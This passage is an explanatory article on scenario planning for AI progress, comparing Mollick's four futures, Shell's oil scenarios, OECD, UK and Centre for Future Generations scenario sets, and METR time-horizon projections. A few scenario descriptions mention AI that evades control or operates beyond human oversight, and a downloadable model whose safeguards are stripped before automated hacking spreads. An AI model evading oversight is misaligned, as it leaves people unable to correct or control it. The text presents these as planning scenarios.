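# Scenario planning for AI futures: preparing for a plateau, slow progress, continued exponential progress and an intelligence explosion

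## The four cases and the idea of planning for several futures

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for an uncertain future by describing several contrasting versions of it and checking plans against each one. It grew out of American military analysis during the Cold War, and the oil company Shell adapted it for business around 1970. Governments and companies now apply it to artificial intelligence because experts disagree widely about how fast the technology will improve. A common set for AI has four cases. In the plateau case, the best systems stop improving much, although use of existing systems still spreads. In the slow case, AI keeps improving, but each gain takes longer than the last. In the exponential case, AI improves at a steady exponential rate but does not reach human level in every area within the planning period. In the explosion case, progress itself speeds up, usually because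 AI does AI research, and systems surpass people at nearly all cognitive work.

That level, at which an AI system matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better successors, which then do the same research faster. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model can lose the label within months without changing.

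### Mollick's four futures

Many general readers met the four cases in *Co-Intelligence* (2024), a book about working with AI by Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Its ninth chapter names them As Good as It Gets, Slow Growth, Exponential Growth and The Machine God.

In the plateau case, As Good as It Gets, AI stays near its 2024 level, either because developers hit a technical limit, such as running out of training text, or because regulators intervene. Mollick thought this unlikely but observed that most people and organisations were planning for it, according to the reading notes *Co-Intelligence*, Ethan Mollick. Under Slow Growth, capability rises by 10 to 20% a year. AI changes the tasks within jobs more than it removes jobs, and the economy creates more jobs than it loses. Under Exponential Growth, AI keeps improving at the pace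 of the early 2020s. AI-assisted hacking, targeted marketing and police use of AI spread faster than governments can regulate them. People find AI companions more interesting than each other, which may relieve loneliness but may also isolate them in new ways. Machines might take over so much work that shorter working weeks and a basic income become realistic.

Slow Growth at a fixed percentage would still be exponential. A quantity growing 20% a year doubles in about four years, and one growing 10% a year doubles in about seven. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, instead describes Mollick's slower course as linear growth, which adds the same amount every year, so each doubling takes longer than the last. The linear reading is closer to the slow case as defined above.

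Readers also differ over what happens in The Machine God. The reading notes describe an AI that becomes sentient, while *Book Review (mini): Co-Intelligence by Ethan Mollick* describes the end of human dominance. These are separate events, since a system could outperform every human researcher without feeling anything. Most planning depends on the system's capability, so the explosion case makes no assumption about sentience.

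Mollick thought the two middle cases were the most likely and the most neglected. Organisations were planning for a plateau, while public debate focused on the danger or promise of superintelligent machines. He wrote that this debate distracts people from "the more likely second and third scenarios" (quoted in the blog post *Living and working with AI*). In those two scenarios, AI is everywhere but people still control it, and the harm comes as many small catastrophes.

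The mini-review objects to Mollick's reasons for setting the largest risks aside, which the reviewer paraphrases as the claims that existential risk is very uncertain and that dwelling on it is disempowering. The reviewer replies that the subject could just as well galvanise people, and compares the choice to writing about wildfires and air pollution while declining to discuss climate change because it would discourage readers. The objection is fair for someone choosing a set of scenarios. How much public attention a future receives has little to do with whether a plan would work in it, and an unlikely case can be worth including because the losses would be so large. Mollick did at least keep the case on his list, because enough serious people were worried about it.

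Mollick's second book on AI, *Co-Existence*, came out on 20 October 2026. In *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*, Mollick (2026) says that his first book described a world of chatbots. His page for *Co-Existence* (2026) calls the new book a field guide to "a time before true AGI". Penguin (2026), the publisher, describes it as centred on the "jagged frontier", the uneven boundary between what AI does well and badly. It is unclear from either description whether the new book keeps the four cases, but Mollick's other writing from the same weeks shows how the weights he gives them have changed.

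In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, Mollick (2026) writes that "we are living in an exponential". His main evidence is the growth in AI systems' time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete at a stated success rate, here at least 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. In figures from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, the time horizon rises from four minutes in 2024 to 17 hours in April 2026, which is eight doublings (4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 minutes). METR then said that its methods could no longer measure the newest systems accurately, and Mollick reports that other studies suggest 17 weeks or more.

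By November Mollick was asking whether the newest models had crossed the upper boundary of the exponential case. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as "an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that a person can do with a computer, which excludes physical work and dealing with other people. He concludes that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, because it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. His view on catastrophe has changed less. In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), he says that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but that the subject crowds out other problems, such as how policy should respond to AI's effect on jobs.

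AI did not plateau in 2024, and a plateau that began now would be very different from the one in the first book. Mollick (2026), in *The Overhang*, argues that the models of September 2026 could already transform large sections of the economy and, with proper guidance, do weeks of human work reliably. An organisation that adopts the plateau case today still has to plan for a great deal of change, and a version of the case copied from a two-year-old document would be out of date.

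### Forecast, scenario and plan

People often use the words "forecast", "scenario" and "plan" loosely. Suppose a school wants to hold a summer fair on its sports field. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, preferably with a probability, such as a 30% chance of rain on Saturday. A scenario is a coherent account of one way the day could go. For example, a storm arrives at eleven, when the stalls are already up, the vans sink into the mud, families crowd into the hall, and the fair takes half its usual money. Nobody is claiming that this will happen. A plan is what the school decides to do, such as putting the stalls on the playground and deciding by Thursday evening whether to move indoors. The school can test its plan against the storm scenario, and might find that the hall holds only half the families.

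A forecast can be checked against events. Mollick (2026) recounts in *The Next Phase of AI* that in 2022 a group of leading forecasters had to name the year in which an AI would win a gold medal at the International Math Olympiad. Such an answer can turn out to be early, late or right. A scenario is useful beforehand because it can expose a weakness in a plan, even if what it describes never happens.

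A scenario also changes several variables together. Working out the fair's takings at 0, 5 and 20 millimetres of rain would be sensitivity analysis, which changes one variable and holds the rest constant. Futurescreening (2015) notes that no variable moves alone in the real world, drawing on research by Chermack and Coons on the papers of Pierre Wack, the planner who led Shell's early scenario work. The four AI cases are only a starting point because, on their own, they vary only the speed of progress. Planners still have to work out what else changes with it.

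### From Kahn to Shell

Herman Kahn, a physicist and military strategist, worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. There he analysed the likely consequences of nuclear war and how a country might improve its chances of surviving one. He had no past nuclear wars to extrapolate from. His scenario approach later interested planners at Shell's French company, including Wack.

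At that time, Shell planned with forecasts that looked six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue, as Wack (1985) describes in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead*. He argues that such forecasts are dangerous because they are often reasonably accurate but fail to anticipate the major shifts that make whole strategies obsolete. Shell's long-range studies had begun to point to such a shift, in which the oil market would soon favour sellers and have almost no spare production capacity.

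The French planners combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas (large or small) and the state's oil policy (liberalised or unchanged), into four scenarios. These gave managers obvious but conflicting strategies and no help in choosing among them. A later set of four for Shell's top management covered a wide span of futures, each internally consistent, but didn't help them choose either. These managers regularly risked millions of dollars on exploratory drilling, so uncertainty itself did not frighten them. But they could use geological theory to judge where to drill, and they had no similar basis for judging the scenarios.

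Wack's team therefore looked for what it could treat as settled. Wack calls these predetermined elements, meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. After heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows of the rain can predict that a flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and the cities downstream some days later. For oil, the team studied each producing country's reserves and its ability to spend its revenue usefully. No country had plenty of both. Saudi Arabia could earn far more from oil than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground, whatever the consuming countries had planned for.

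In September 1972 the planners presented six scenarios in two families. The A family assumed a disruption of oil supply, and the B family assumed that enough oil would somehow appear. The planners nicknamed one of the B scenarios "three miracles" because it required large discoveries in every oil province at once, producers willing to run down their reserves to benefit their customers, and no war, accident or surge in demand in a system without spare capacity. It was meant to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as they were.

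### Changing what managers assume

The presentation impressed its audience, but over the following months Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on it. This led him to the claim his articles are best known for, that managers make decisions using a mental model of their world, built from experience. He argued that a study that doesn't change this model has little effect, however good its analysis, so the planner's real job is to change the assumptions of the people who decide.

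This changed the design of the 1973 scenarios. The planners dropped the B family and made disruption the baseline, comparing Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. They told exploration managers that they would lose most of their concessions, and refiners that their industry was about to become a low-growth one. Wack also held that a set needs one surprise-free scenario, close to what managers already expect, because managers who recognise nothing in the set reject the whole exercise. Such a future rarely arrives. The plateau case can serve this purpose in a set of AI scenarios if, as Mollick thought, most organisations already assume it.

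The oil embargo came in October 1973. Shell's 1972 scenarios had included the disruption but placed it in 1975. This account is from the man who ran the exercise, writing twelve years later, and he concedes that the embargo itself convinced any managers who still had doubts. In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) add that later Shell scenarios, though perhaps less brilliant, had far more impact because senior leaders felt more ownership of them. They also say that the practice became established only after training, coordination and a redesign of the company's planning system.

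Wack criticized scenarios that managers could not use. His second article, *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids* (1985), opens with a futurist who had just presented six scenarios and wanted his opinion; Wack eventually called the work "impenetrable". By then he had decided that his own six scenarios of 1972 were far too many. Four is more common today. The OECD has built four scenarios for AI, and Shell has included AI in its recent scenarios. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (2026) lists AI, tariffs and forced migration among the conditions that now make business hard to plan.

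### Cases that part faster than plans can change

Shell's planners also tested what would happen if they were wrong about the disruption. They wrote two "phantom" scenarios, which delayed it by 5 and by 15 years, and used them to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. The delays matched the 5 years a new oil facility typically took to bring into service and the 15 years it took to pay off.

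AI futures diverge much faster over the same lead times. If some measure of capability grows by 20% a year, it reaches about two and a half times its starting level after five years. If it doubles every six months, somewhat more slowly than the time horizon did between 2024 and April 2026, it reaches about a thousand times that level. An organisation has to decide whether to build at the start, when both paths are at the same point. On Shell's five-year schedule, a facility approved in early 2024 would open in 2029. By April 2026, with nearly three years of construction left, METR's measure had doubled eight times and passed the limit of what METR could measure.

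Mollick traces many current worries about AI to how slowly human systems and processes change compared with the technology. Organizations can revise their budgets from one year to the next, at some cost, but buildings and professional training are harder to change. If a college redesigns a four-year degree for students entering in 2027, the first of them will graduate in 2031. The college has to settle most of the curriculum before anyone can tell which of the four cases those graduates will work in.

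## Choosing the uncertainties and reducing them to a few scenarios

The four cases differ in how fast AI improves. A college planning a four-year degree would also want to know who will control the best systems when its students graduate, what those systems will cost, and how many employers will use them. It cannot write a scenario for every combination of answers, so it has to choose which uncertainties to vary and which combinations to write up.

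Planners look for critical uncertainties, which are factors that greatly affect the outcome and are very hard to predict. Factors that matter but are fairly predictable go into the background of every scenario, much like Wack's predetermined elements. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which officials first drew up in 2023, assumes in every scenario that the leading models will keep improving over the next few years and that only a few companies will compete at the frontier. Both assumptions have held so far.

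### A single axis for speed

The simplest sets of scenarios vary only the speed of progress. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses such a set. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) reviewed research, interviewed experts and extrapolated past trends to produce four scenarios for 2030: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. They concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of the four.

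A single axis is easy to explain, and it suits economic modelling because so little changes between scenarios. In *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, Korinek (2023) modelled output and wages in a business-as-usual scenario and two AGI scenarios. Wages rise at first in all three but later collapse in the AGI scenarios, where output grows much faster because labour shortages no longer limit it. Korinek adds that regulation, organisational friction and chip shortages could delay the use of AGI after it becomes technically possible, a delay that scenarios varying only technical progress leave out.

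It also doesn't specify how widely people use AI. The broadcasting industry site NAB Amplify quotes Mollick as saying that even if work on the core models stopped, there would be "another 10 years of just making it work better" with tools and in industry. In the plateau case, therefore, either most firms or only a few could have reorganised around AI by 2030. Ownership is also unspecified. One company or fifty might own the systems in Progress Continues, and a competition regulator would need a different plan for each case. Hobbs and colleagues discuss ownership, regulation and public opinion, but mainly as influences on the speed of progress.

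Hobbs and colleagues also simplify by assuming, in the four main scenarios, that the relative rates of progress on different AI abilities stay roughly as they are now. They relax this assumption in two variants of each scenario. The variants of Progress Continues, for example, are called Forgetful AI and Digital-Only AI. A warehouse operator might care more about whether AI stays digital than about whether progress slows. The variants are useful to such users, but they do not add ownership or adoption.

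### Two axes

Planners who add a second uncertainty usually take two extremes of each and write a scenario for each of the four combinations. Shell's French planners did this with gas supply and oil policy. The four futures in the World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) combine fast or gradual AI progress with a prepared or unprepared workforce.

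The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, uses the speed of progress and the concentration of development, meaning whether one dominant actor or many competitors build the most advanced systems. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, place five scenarios on a chart with these axes:

- **Plateau:** AI reaches technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications.
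- **Big AI:** A few companies deploy capable AI agents and tighten their hold on the market.
- **Arms Race:** The United States and China compete for advanced AI, with only a narrow gap between them.
- **Diplomacy:** A major AI incident slows development.
- **Take-off:** AI systems improve themselves at an accelerating pace and eventually operate beyond human oversight.

Each scenario has two endings. The two endings of Plateau diverge in 2027, when a fictional company finishes an enormous training run. In A Bright Winter, the new system disappoints and investment dries up, but cheap AI tools spread through daily life anyway. In Decentralised Mayhem, the run succeeds and a rival publishes a comparable model for anyone to download. A research collective then removes the model's safeguards, and automated hacking overwhelms smaller companies and local governments.

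Decentralised Mayhem fits awkwardly in the Plateau scenario because it begins with a large jump in capability. The chart also has five scenarios but only four combinations of extremes, so at least two scenarios must share a combination, and something outside the chart has to distinguish them. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not defined the axes precisely and that the positions are approximate.

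The speed axis also combines the pace of progress with its cause and the kind of AI it produces. In the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, "fast" means AI-automated research drives rapid growth towards autonomous, general-purpose agents, while "gradual" means progress plateaus and narrower systems take over. Continued exponential progress could come from human researchers without much automation, a case that does not fit well at either end.

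Two axes work best when the two uncertainties are independent. Suppose rapid progress needs training runs that only two companies can afford. Rapid progress with many competing developers is then hard to believe, and planners have to drop that scenario or find a special reason for it. Using only two axes also means leaving out any other uncertainty, however important.

### Morphological analysis

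Morphological analysis allows for more uncertainties. Planners list several of them, give each a few possible outcomes, and check which combinations of outcomes could occur together. They then choose their scenarios from those combinations.

The Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts for its first set of scenarios. It grouped 27 narrow uncertainties into five broad ones: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. For each, it wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For capability, one outcome was gradually improving systems that respond to requests under human oversight, and the other was an early AGI that sets its own goals and improves itself.

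Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 2⁵, or 32, combinations. The office tested whether each outcome was consistent with those of the other uncertainties, a total of 40 pairs. If planners decided that low capability could not coexist with high use, for example, they would rule out 8 of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties can vary in 2³ ways. The tests left 13 combinations. Experts then voted, which helped the office settle on five that it considered sufficiently diverse and interesting.

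The office called its paired extremes "an unrealistically binary simplification" and used them only to narrow the list. It then restored detail by scoring each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty.

The Centre for Future Generations chose its scenarios using a larger version of the same method, so its two axes simplify the result. It started with 25 factors, kept nine, and turned them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can make the whole AI research and development process at least three times faster. The answers to the nine questions can be combined in 512 ways. The centre discarded combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised these with the help of 20 outside experts.

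Some of the centre's exclusions are close to pure logic. An American developer cannot be a year ahead of every competitor if the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Others depend on judgement. The centre ruled out an escalating AI race between the American and Chinese governments without automated AI research, because it thought AI would probably not become such a high security priority without the gains from automation. This removes a future in which both governments spend heavily because they expect those gains, and the gains never arrive. The centre also left out a future with powerful, freely downloadable models but no large-scale misuse, because it thought misuse more relevant to policy, not because it considered this future unlikely.

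A future's absence from a set built this way is therefore weak evidence that it is implausible. The Government Office for Science excluded new UK policies from its first set of scenarios so that officials could use the scenarios to test such policies. Most of the experts it spoke to thought that good outcomes would require government action, so it left out largely favourable futures.

The initial choice of uncertainties matters as much as the filtering. The Centre for Future Generations treats the spread of AI and the loss of jobs as consequences of other factors, so neither is among its nine questions. The British office treats adoption as a separate uncertainty, which seems better for most organisations because capability and use have moved at different speeds. According to the office's 2026 figures, only about one in four UK firms used AI, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms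 did.

### Equal capability, different outcomes

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) has six uncertainties, with labour displacement now separate from adoption. Each uncertainty is a scale whose ends are the limits of what the office considers plausible for 2030.

| Uncertainty | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Progress slows; AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | Progress accelerates; AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities |
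| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolise frontier AI; high costs limit public access | Many companies and countries compete; everyone can afford frontier systems |
| Security | AI often acts in unintended ways and evades control; severe misuse is widespread | AI acts as intended and stays under human control; misuse is less frequent and less severe |
| Adoption | People and businesses use AI regularly, but mainly for certain tasks and with limited autonomy | AI is present throughout the economy and daily life, with considerable autonomy |
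| Labour displacement | AI mostly assists workers, and many new roles appear | AI mostly replaces workers, and fewer new roles appear |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry causes fragmentation and conflict | Countries still compete but agree on shared standards |

The five scenarios have these scores:

| Uncertainty | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
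| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and model access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The numbers rank outcomes but do not measure them, so adding them up or treating a 4 as twice a 2 makes no sense. They are also approximate. For example, the office gives Slow Burn a 2 for access in an annex but a 3 in the scenario itself.

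Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3 for capability. In both scenarios, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can automate most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, law, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Firms mainly use AI to produce more, many new jobs appear, and unemployment stays stable. Real wages grow at a rate last seen in the 2000s.

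In Transformation Economy, two American companies develop the leading systems, and most firms automate many of the jobs people can do remotely. Only half of the workers who lose their jobs find new ones, and unemployment rises to recession levels. Much of the profit goes abroad. Consumers spend less, which cancels almost all the growth the UK expected from AI. For a finance ministry forecasting tax revenue, this future may look more like Slow Burn, where AI adds little to growth, than like Augmented Growth.

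The office designed its scenarios to contrast, so planners cannot use this pair to estimate how likely equally capable AI is to produce such different economies. They can still check a policy against the two coherent accounts. If the speed of AI progress were the only axis, both scenarios would fall under the same case.

### The temptation to pick the middle

One objection to small sets is that people will treat the middle scenario as the forecast and ignore the others. A set of three makes this especially easy. A set of four has no single middle, but readers can still discard both ends. Mollick's advice to concentrate on his two middle cases comes close to this.

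That advice rested on likelihood, which is a reasonable basis for giving some cases more attention. A scenario's position in the list is a poor reason to do so, because it depends on how the authors divided the possibilities. The OECD paper has separate variants of Progress Accelerates for AGI and for superintelligence. If Hobbs and colleagues had replaced Progress Accelerates with these two as full scenarios, they would have had five scenarios, with Progress Continues in the middle.

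A middle scenario can also go out of date quickly. In Progress Continues, AI systems in 2030 can do many professional tasks that would take a person a month. Mollick reports a time horizon of 17 weeks or more for 2026, which is already longer than a month, although task length alone does not show how many kinds of professional work AI can do.

Adding uncertainties makes it harder to identify a middle scenario. Augmented Growth is in the middle for capability but scores highest on both security and cooperation. Readers can still rank such scenarios by speed, as the Centre for Future Generations does in its projections. There, the computing power used for the largest training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau, 3 in Big AI, 3.25 in Arms Race and Diplomacy, and 3.5 in Take-off.

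Not everyone settles on the middle, either. The UK's health department dropped the two slow British scenarios and kept the other three, including Take-Off. The Government Office for Science advises policy teams to test their plans against all five. This makes a team work out what would go wrong in the scenarios at both extremes before it can dismiss them.

### Five sets compared

The table below places five sets of scenarios under the four cases. "Poor fit" means a scenario matches only part of the definition of its case.

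Two of the scenario sets have no plateau. Even the lowest capability score in the 2026 British set represents AI substantially better than that year's systems. In the World Economic Forum's Stalled Progress, AI keeps advancing gradually, but workers lack the skills to use it. The Forum's set also has no intelligence explosion. The OECD's similarly named Progress Stalls does describe a plateau, with AI in 2030 roughly as capable as it was in 2025.

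The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios are the hardest to match to the four cases. Progress in Big AI is steady and moderate, between the slow and exponential cases. Arms Race includes automated AI research, the usual cause of an intelligence explosion, but the centre's projections for that research exceed the top of its scale only in Take-off. Progress in Diplomacy starts fast and slows after the incident, so the scenario shifts from one case to another. Mollick's Slow Growth fits the slow case only on the linear reading.

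| Set | Plateau case | Slow case | Exponential case | Explosion case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mollick, 2024 | As Good as It Gets | Slow Growth (poor fit if the percentage is fixed) | Exponential Growth | The Machine God |
| OECD: Hobbs and colleagues | Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates |
| UK: Government Office for Science, 2026 | None | Slow Burn; Open Frontier | Augmented Growth; Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
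| Centre for Future Generations | Plateau (poor fit for the Decentralised Mayhem ending) | Big AI (poor fit) | Arms Race (poor fit); Diplomacy (poor fit) | Take-off |
| World Economic Forum | None | Co-Pilot Economy; Stalled Progress | Supercharged Progress; The Age of Displacement | None |

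## Turning each case into measurable AI abilities

Two planners can agree that AI progress will slow and still picture very different systems in 2030. Describing each scenario in numbers makes such differences visible. Hobbs and colleagues use two kinds of number for each OECD scenario: the length of task that AI systems can complete, which they take mainly from METR's work on time horizons, and scores for nine human abilities. Their evidence ends in October 2025, and they call the projections illustrative.

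### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One short task, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours, and the longest tasks take about 30. Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks, and the length of each of these tasks is the geometric mean of the successful times. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human timings.

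METR then ran each AI system about eight times on every task, marked each run as a success or a failure, and fitted this curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β) (METR, 2026). GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.83, which gives GPT-5 roughly a one-in-four chance of completing an eight-hour task.

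A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The human times come from people who were new to the problem, so they are closer to what a new hire would need than to what someone who knows the project would need. GPT-5's even chance of success near its horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

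Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of successive models against their release dates and found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The OECD rounds this to seven months.

### Four growth rules

Hobbs and colleagues apply a different rule to the horizon in each scenario:

- **Progress Stalls:** the horizon doubles once more and stops.
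- **Progress Slows:** each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before.
- **Progress Continues:** each doubling takes seven months.
- **Progress Accelerates:** each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

Let d be the length of the first doubling, here seven months, and q the factor by which each doubling time changes. In Progress Slows, q is 1.3, so the first three doublings take 7, 9.1 and 11.8 months. The time needed for n doublings is a geometric series:

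t = d + dq + dq² + … + dqⁿ⁻¹

Multiplying both sides by q and subtracting the original line cancels everything except the two end terms, which leaves qt − t = dqⁿ − d. Therefore:

t = d(qⁿ − 1)/(q − 1)

When q is 1, every term is the same and t = dn. To find the horizon on a given date, solve for n:

n = ln(1 + (q − 1)t/d) / ln q

After n doublings, the horizon is 137 × 2ⁿ minutes. August 2025 to June 2030 is 58 months, which is enough for 4.8 doublings in Progress Slows and gives a horizon of about 3,700 minutes. The table compares all four results with the OECD's printed figures. In its working-time column, a month is 167 hours.

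| Scenario | q | Doublings by June 2030 | Computed horizon | In working time | OECD's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | – | 1 | 4.6 hours | About half a day | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | 1.3 | 4.8 | 2.6 days | 62 hours | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | 1 | 8.3 | 30 days | 4.3 months | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | 0.9 | 16.7 | 28 years | 125 years | >1 month |

The OECD seems to round down, which explains the first two rows. Eight doublings produce its figure of 24 days. They take 56 months, which is also the time from October 2025, when the OECD's evidence ends, to June 2030.

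The paper's annex also misstates GPT-5's horizon as 217 minutes in the text, while the table of starting values gives 137. METR's figure was 2 hours and 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, so someone probably read 2:17 as 217. The printed projections match the lower number.

The OECD's Progress Slows scenario is slower than exponential growth, but its monthly gains still increase, from about 20 minutes of task length during the first doubling to about 71 during the fourth. Linear growth, which is one reading of Mollick's Slow Growth, would require each doubling to take twice as long as the last (q = 2). That gives a horizon of 21 hours in June 2030, about a third of the horizon in the OECD's slow case. A planner who writes "slow progress" into a scenario should therefore say which curve they mean. All four OECD curves may already be too low, since METR measured a horizon of 17 hours in April 2026,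 which was above all of them.

### Where the accelerating curve ends

With q at 0.9, qⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total time for n doublings approaches 7/(1 − 0.9), or 70 months, and the curve becomes infinite in June 2031. The next doubling always takes a tenth of the time left before that date, so in June 2030, with 12 months left, it takes 1.2 months.

If each doubling of the time horizon takes a constant percentage less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date, however small the percentage. Kwa and colleagues note that an AGI could technically have an infinite horizon. If a system succeeds more than half the time on tasks of every length, there is no length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Its ability is still finite, but the time horizon can no longer measure it.

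Hobbs and colleagues avoid the problem by capping the time horizons they report at one month, because they assume that longer horizons are no longer a useful indicator. They report anything longer as ">1 month", so the label covers both a five-week horizon and the 28 years computed for the Progress Accelerates scenario.

Their month is 43,830 minutes, which is a calendar month of 24-hour days. People do not work around the clock, and Kwa and colleagues use a working month of 167 hours, less than a quarter as long. The choice changes when each curve reaches "a month":

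| Scenario | Working month | Calendar month |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Slows | July 2033 | December 2040 |
| Progress Continues | March 2029 | June 2030 |
| Progress Accelerates | Mid-2028 | January 2029 |

The 24 days in Progress Continues are 24-hour days, so they come to about three and a half months of full-time work, although the scenario's summary describes tasks that take a person roughly one month. Anyone using the OECD's numbers to plan staffing should convert them to working hours first.

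Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary" and test how much the scenario's timing depends on it. If each doubling were 30% faster than the last, the capabilities in Progress Accelerates would arrive in 2027. With doublings 3% faster, they would arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration, in 2037. A threshold of 20 doublings reproduces these dates. That is a horizon of 273 years of round-the-clock work, so the test relies on a part of the curve where the OECD assumes the measure is no longer useful. The test still shows that a modest change in the assumed acceleration can move the scenario by years.

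### Seven kinds of task

Hobbs and colleagues project seven kinds of task, including software. Each kind has its own starting length and doubling time, but the researchers have less data for the six kinds other than software. The last four columns give the OECD's published 50% horizons for mid-2030.

| Task | Starting length | Doubling time | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
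| Scientific questions | 741 min | 2.5 months | 1 day | >1 month | 1 month | >1 month |
| Mathematics | 119 min | 2.9 months | 3 hours | 17 days | >1 month | >1 month |
| Software | 137 min | 7 months | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | >1 month |
| Driving | 93 min | 20 months | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |
| Computer use | 1.8 min | 4 months | 3 min | 3 hours | >1 month | >1 month |
| Web navigation | 2.5 min | 5 months | 4 min | 1 hour | 14 days | >1 month |
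| Simulated robotics | 1.8 min | 6 months | 3 min | 1 hour | 2 days | >1 month |

One entry for scientific questions must be a mistake, because their horizon cannot be longer in Progress Slows than in Progress Continues. At a doubling every 2.5 months, that horizon would also pass one month within 15 months. Driving has the same figure in the two fastest scenarios for a different reason. Its horizon doubles only about three times by 2030, so slightly faster doubling has little effect.

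These differences matter more to some organisations than the choice of scenario. A haulage company's self-driving vehicles would go 10 hours without human help in Progress Slows and a day in Progress Accelerates. For a firm whose staff fill in forms on screen, the comparable figures are three hours in Progress Slows and more than a month in Progress Continues.

### Nine abilities on a five-point scale

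Task length leaves out much of what people do at work, such as calming an angry customer or learning a new procedure. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators cover nine abilities on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. Hobbs and colleagues give hypothetical scores for the best systems of 2030 in each scenario:

| Ability | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
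| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Metacognition here means a system's ability to check its own reasoning and judge how confident it should be. Robotic intelligence means acting independently in a natural environment.

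The scores show differences between the scenarios that a single time horizon does not capture. Progress Slows and Progress Continues have the same score for social interaction, so a care home might plan similarly for both. Progress Continues scores a point higher for problem solving, which would matter to a research laboratory. The variants of each scenario change particular scores. Forgetful AI, for example, matches Progress Continues on creativity and vision but scores a point lower for memory, problem solving and social interaction.

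The scale is coarse, so the table shows no change for the five of nine abilities that improve by less than a full point in Progress Slows. The scale also ends at human level, so Hobbs and colleagues write ">5" for seven abilities in their Superintelligence variant. The starting scores describe AI in late 2024, and Progress Stalls keeps them unchanged, although its systems are supposed to resemble the best ones of 2025.

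No formula connects these scores to the horizons, and Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of categories do not match directly. Anyone can recompute the horizons from a stated rule, but the scores are judgements, so a planner who disagrees with one can only replace it with another judgement.

### Errors in the starting point and the growth rate

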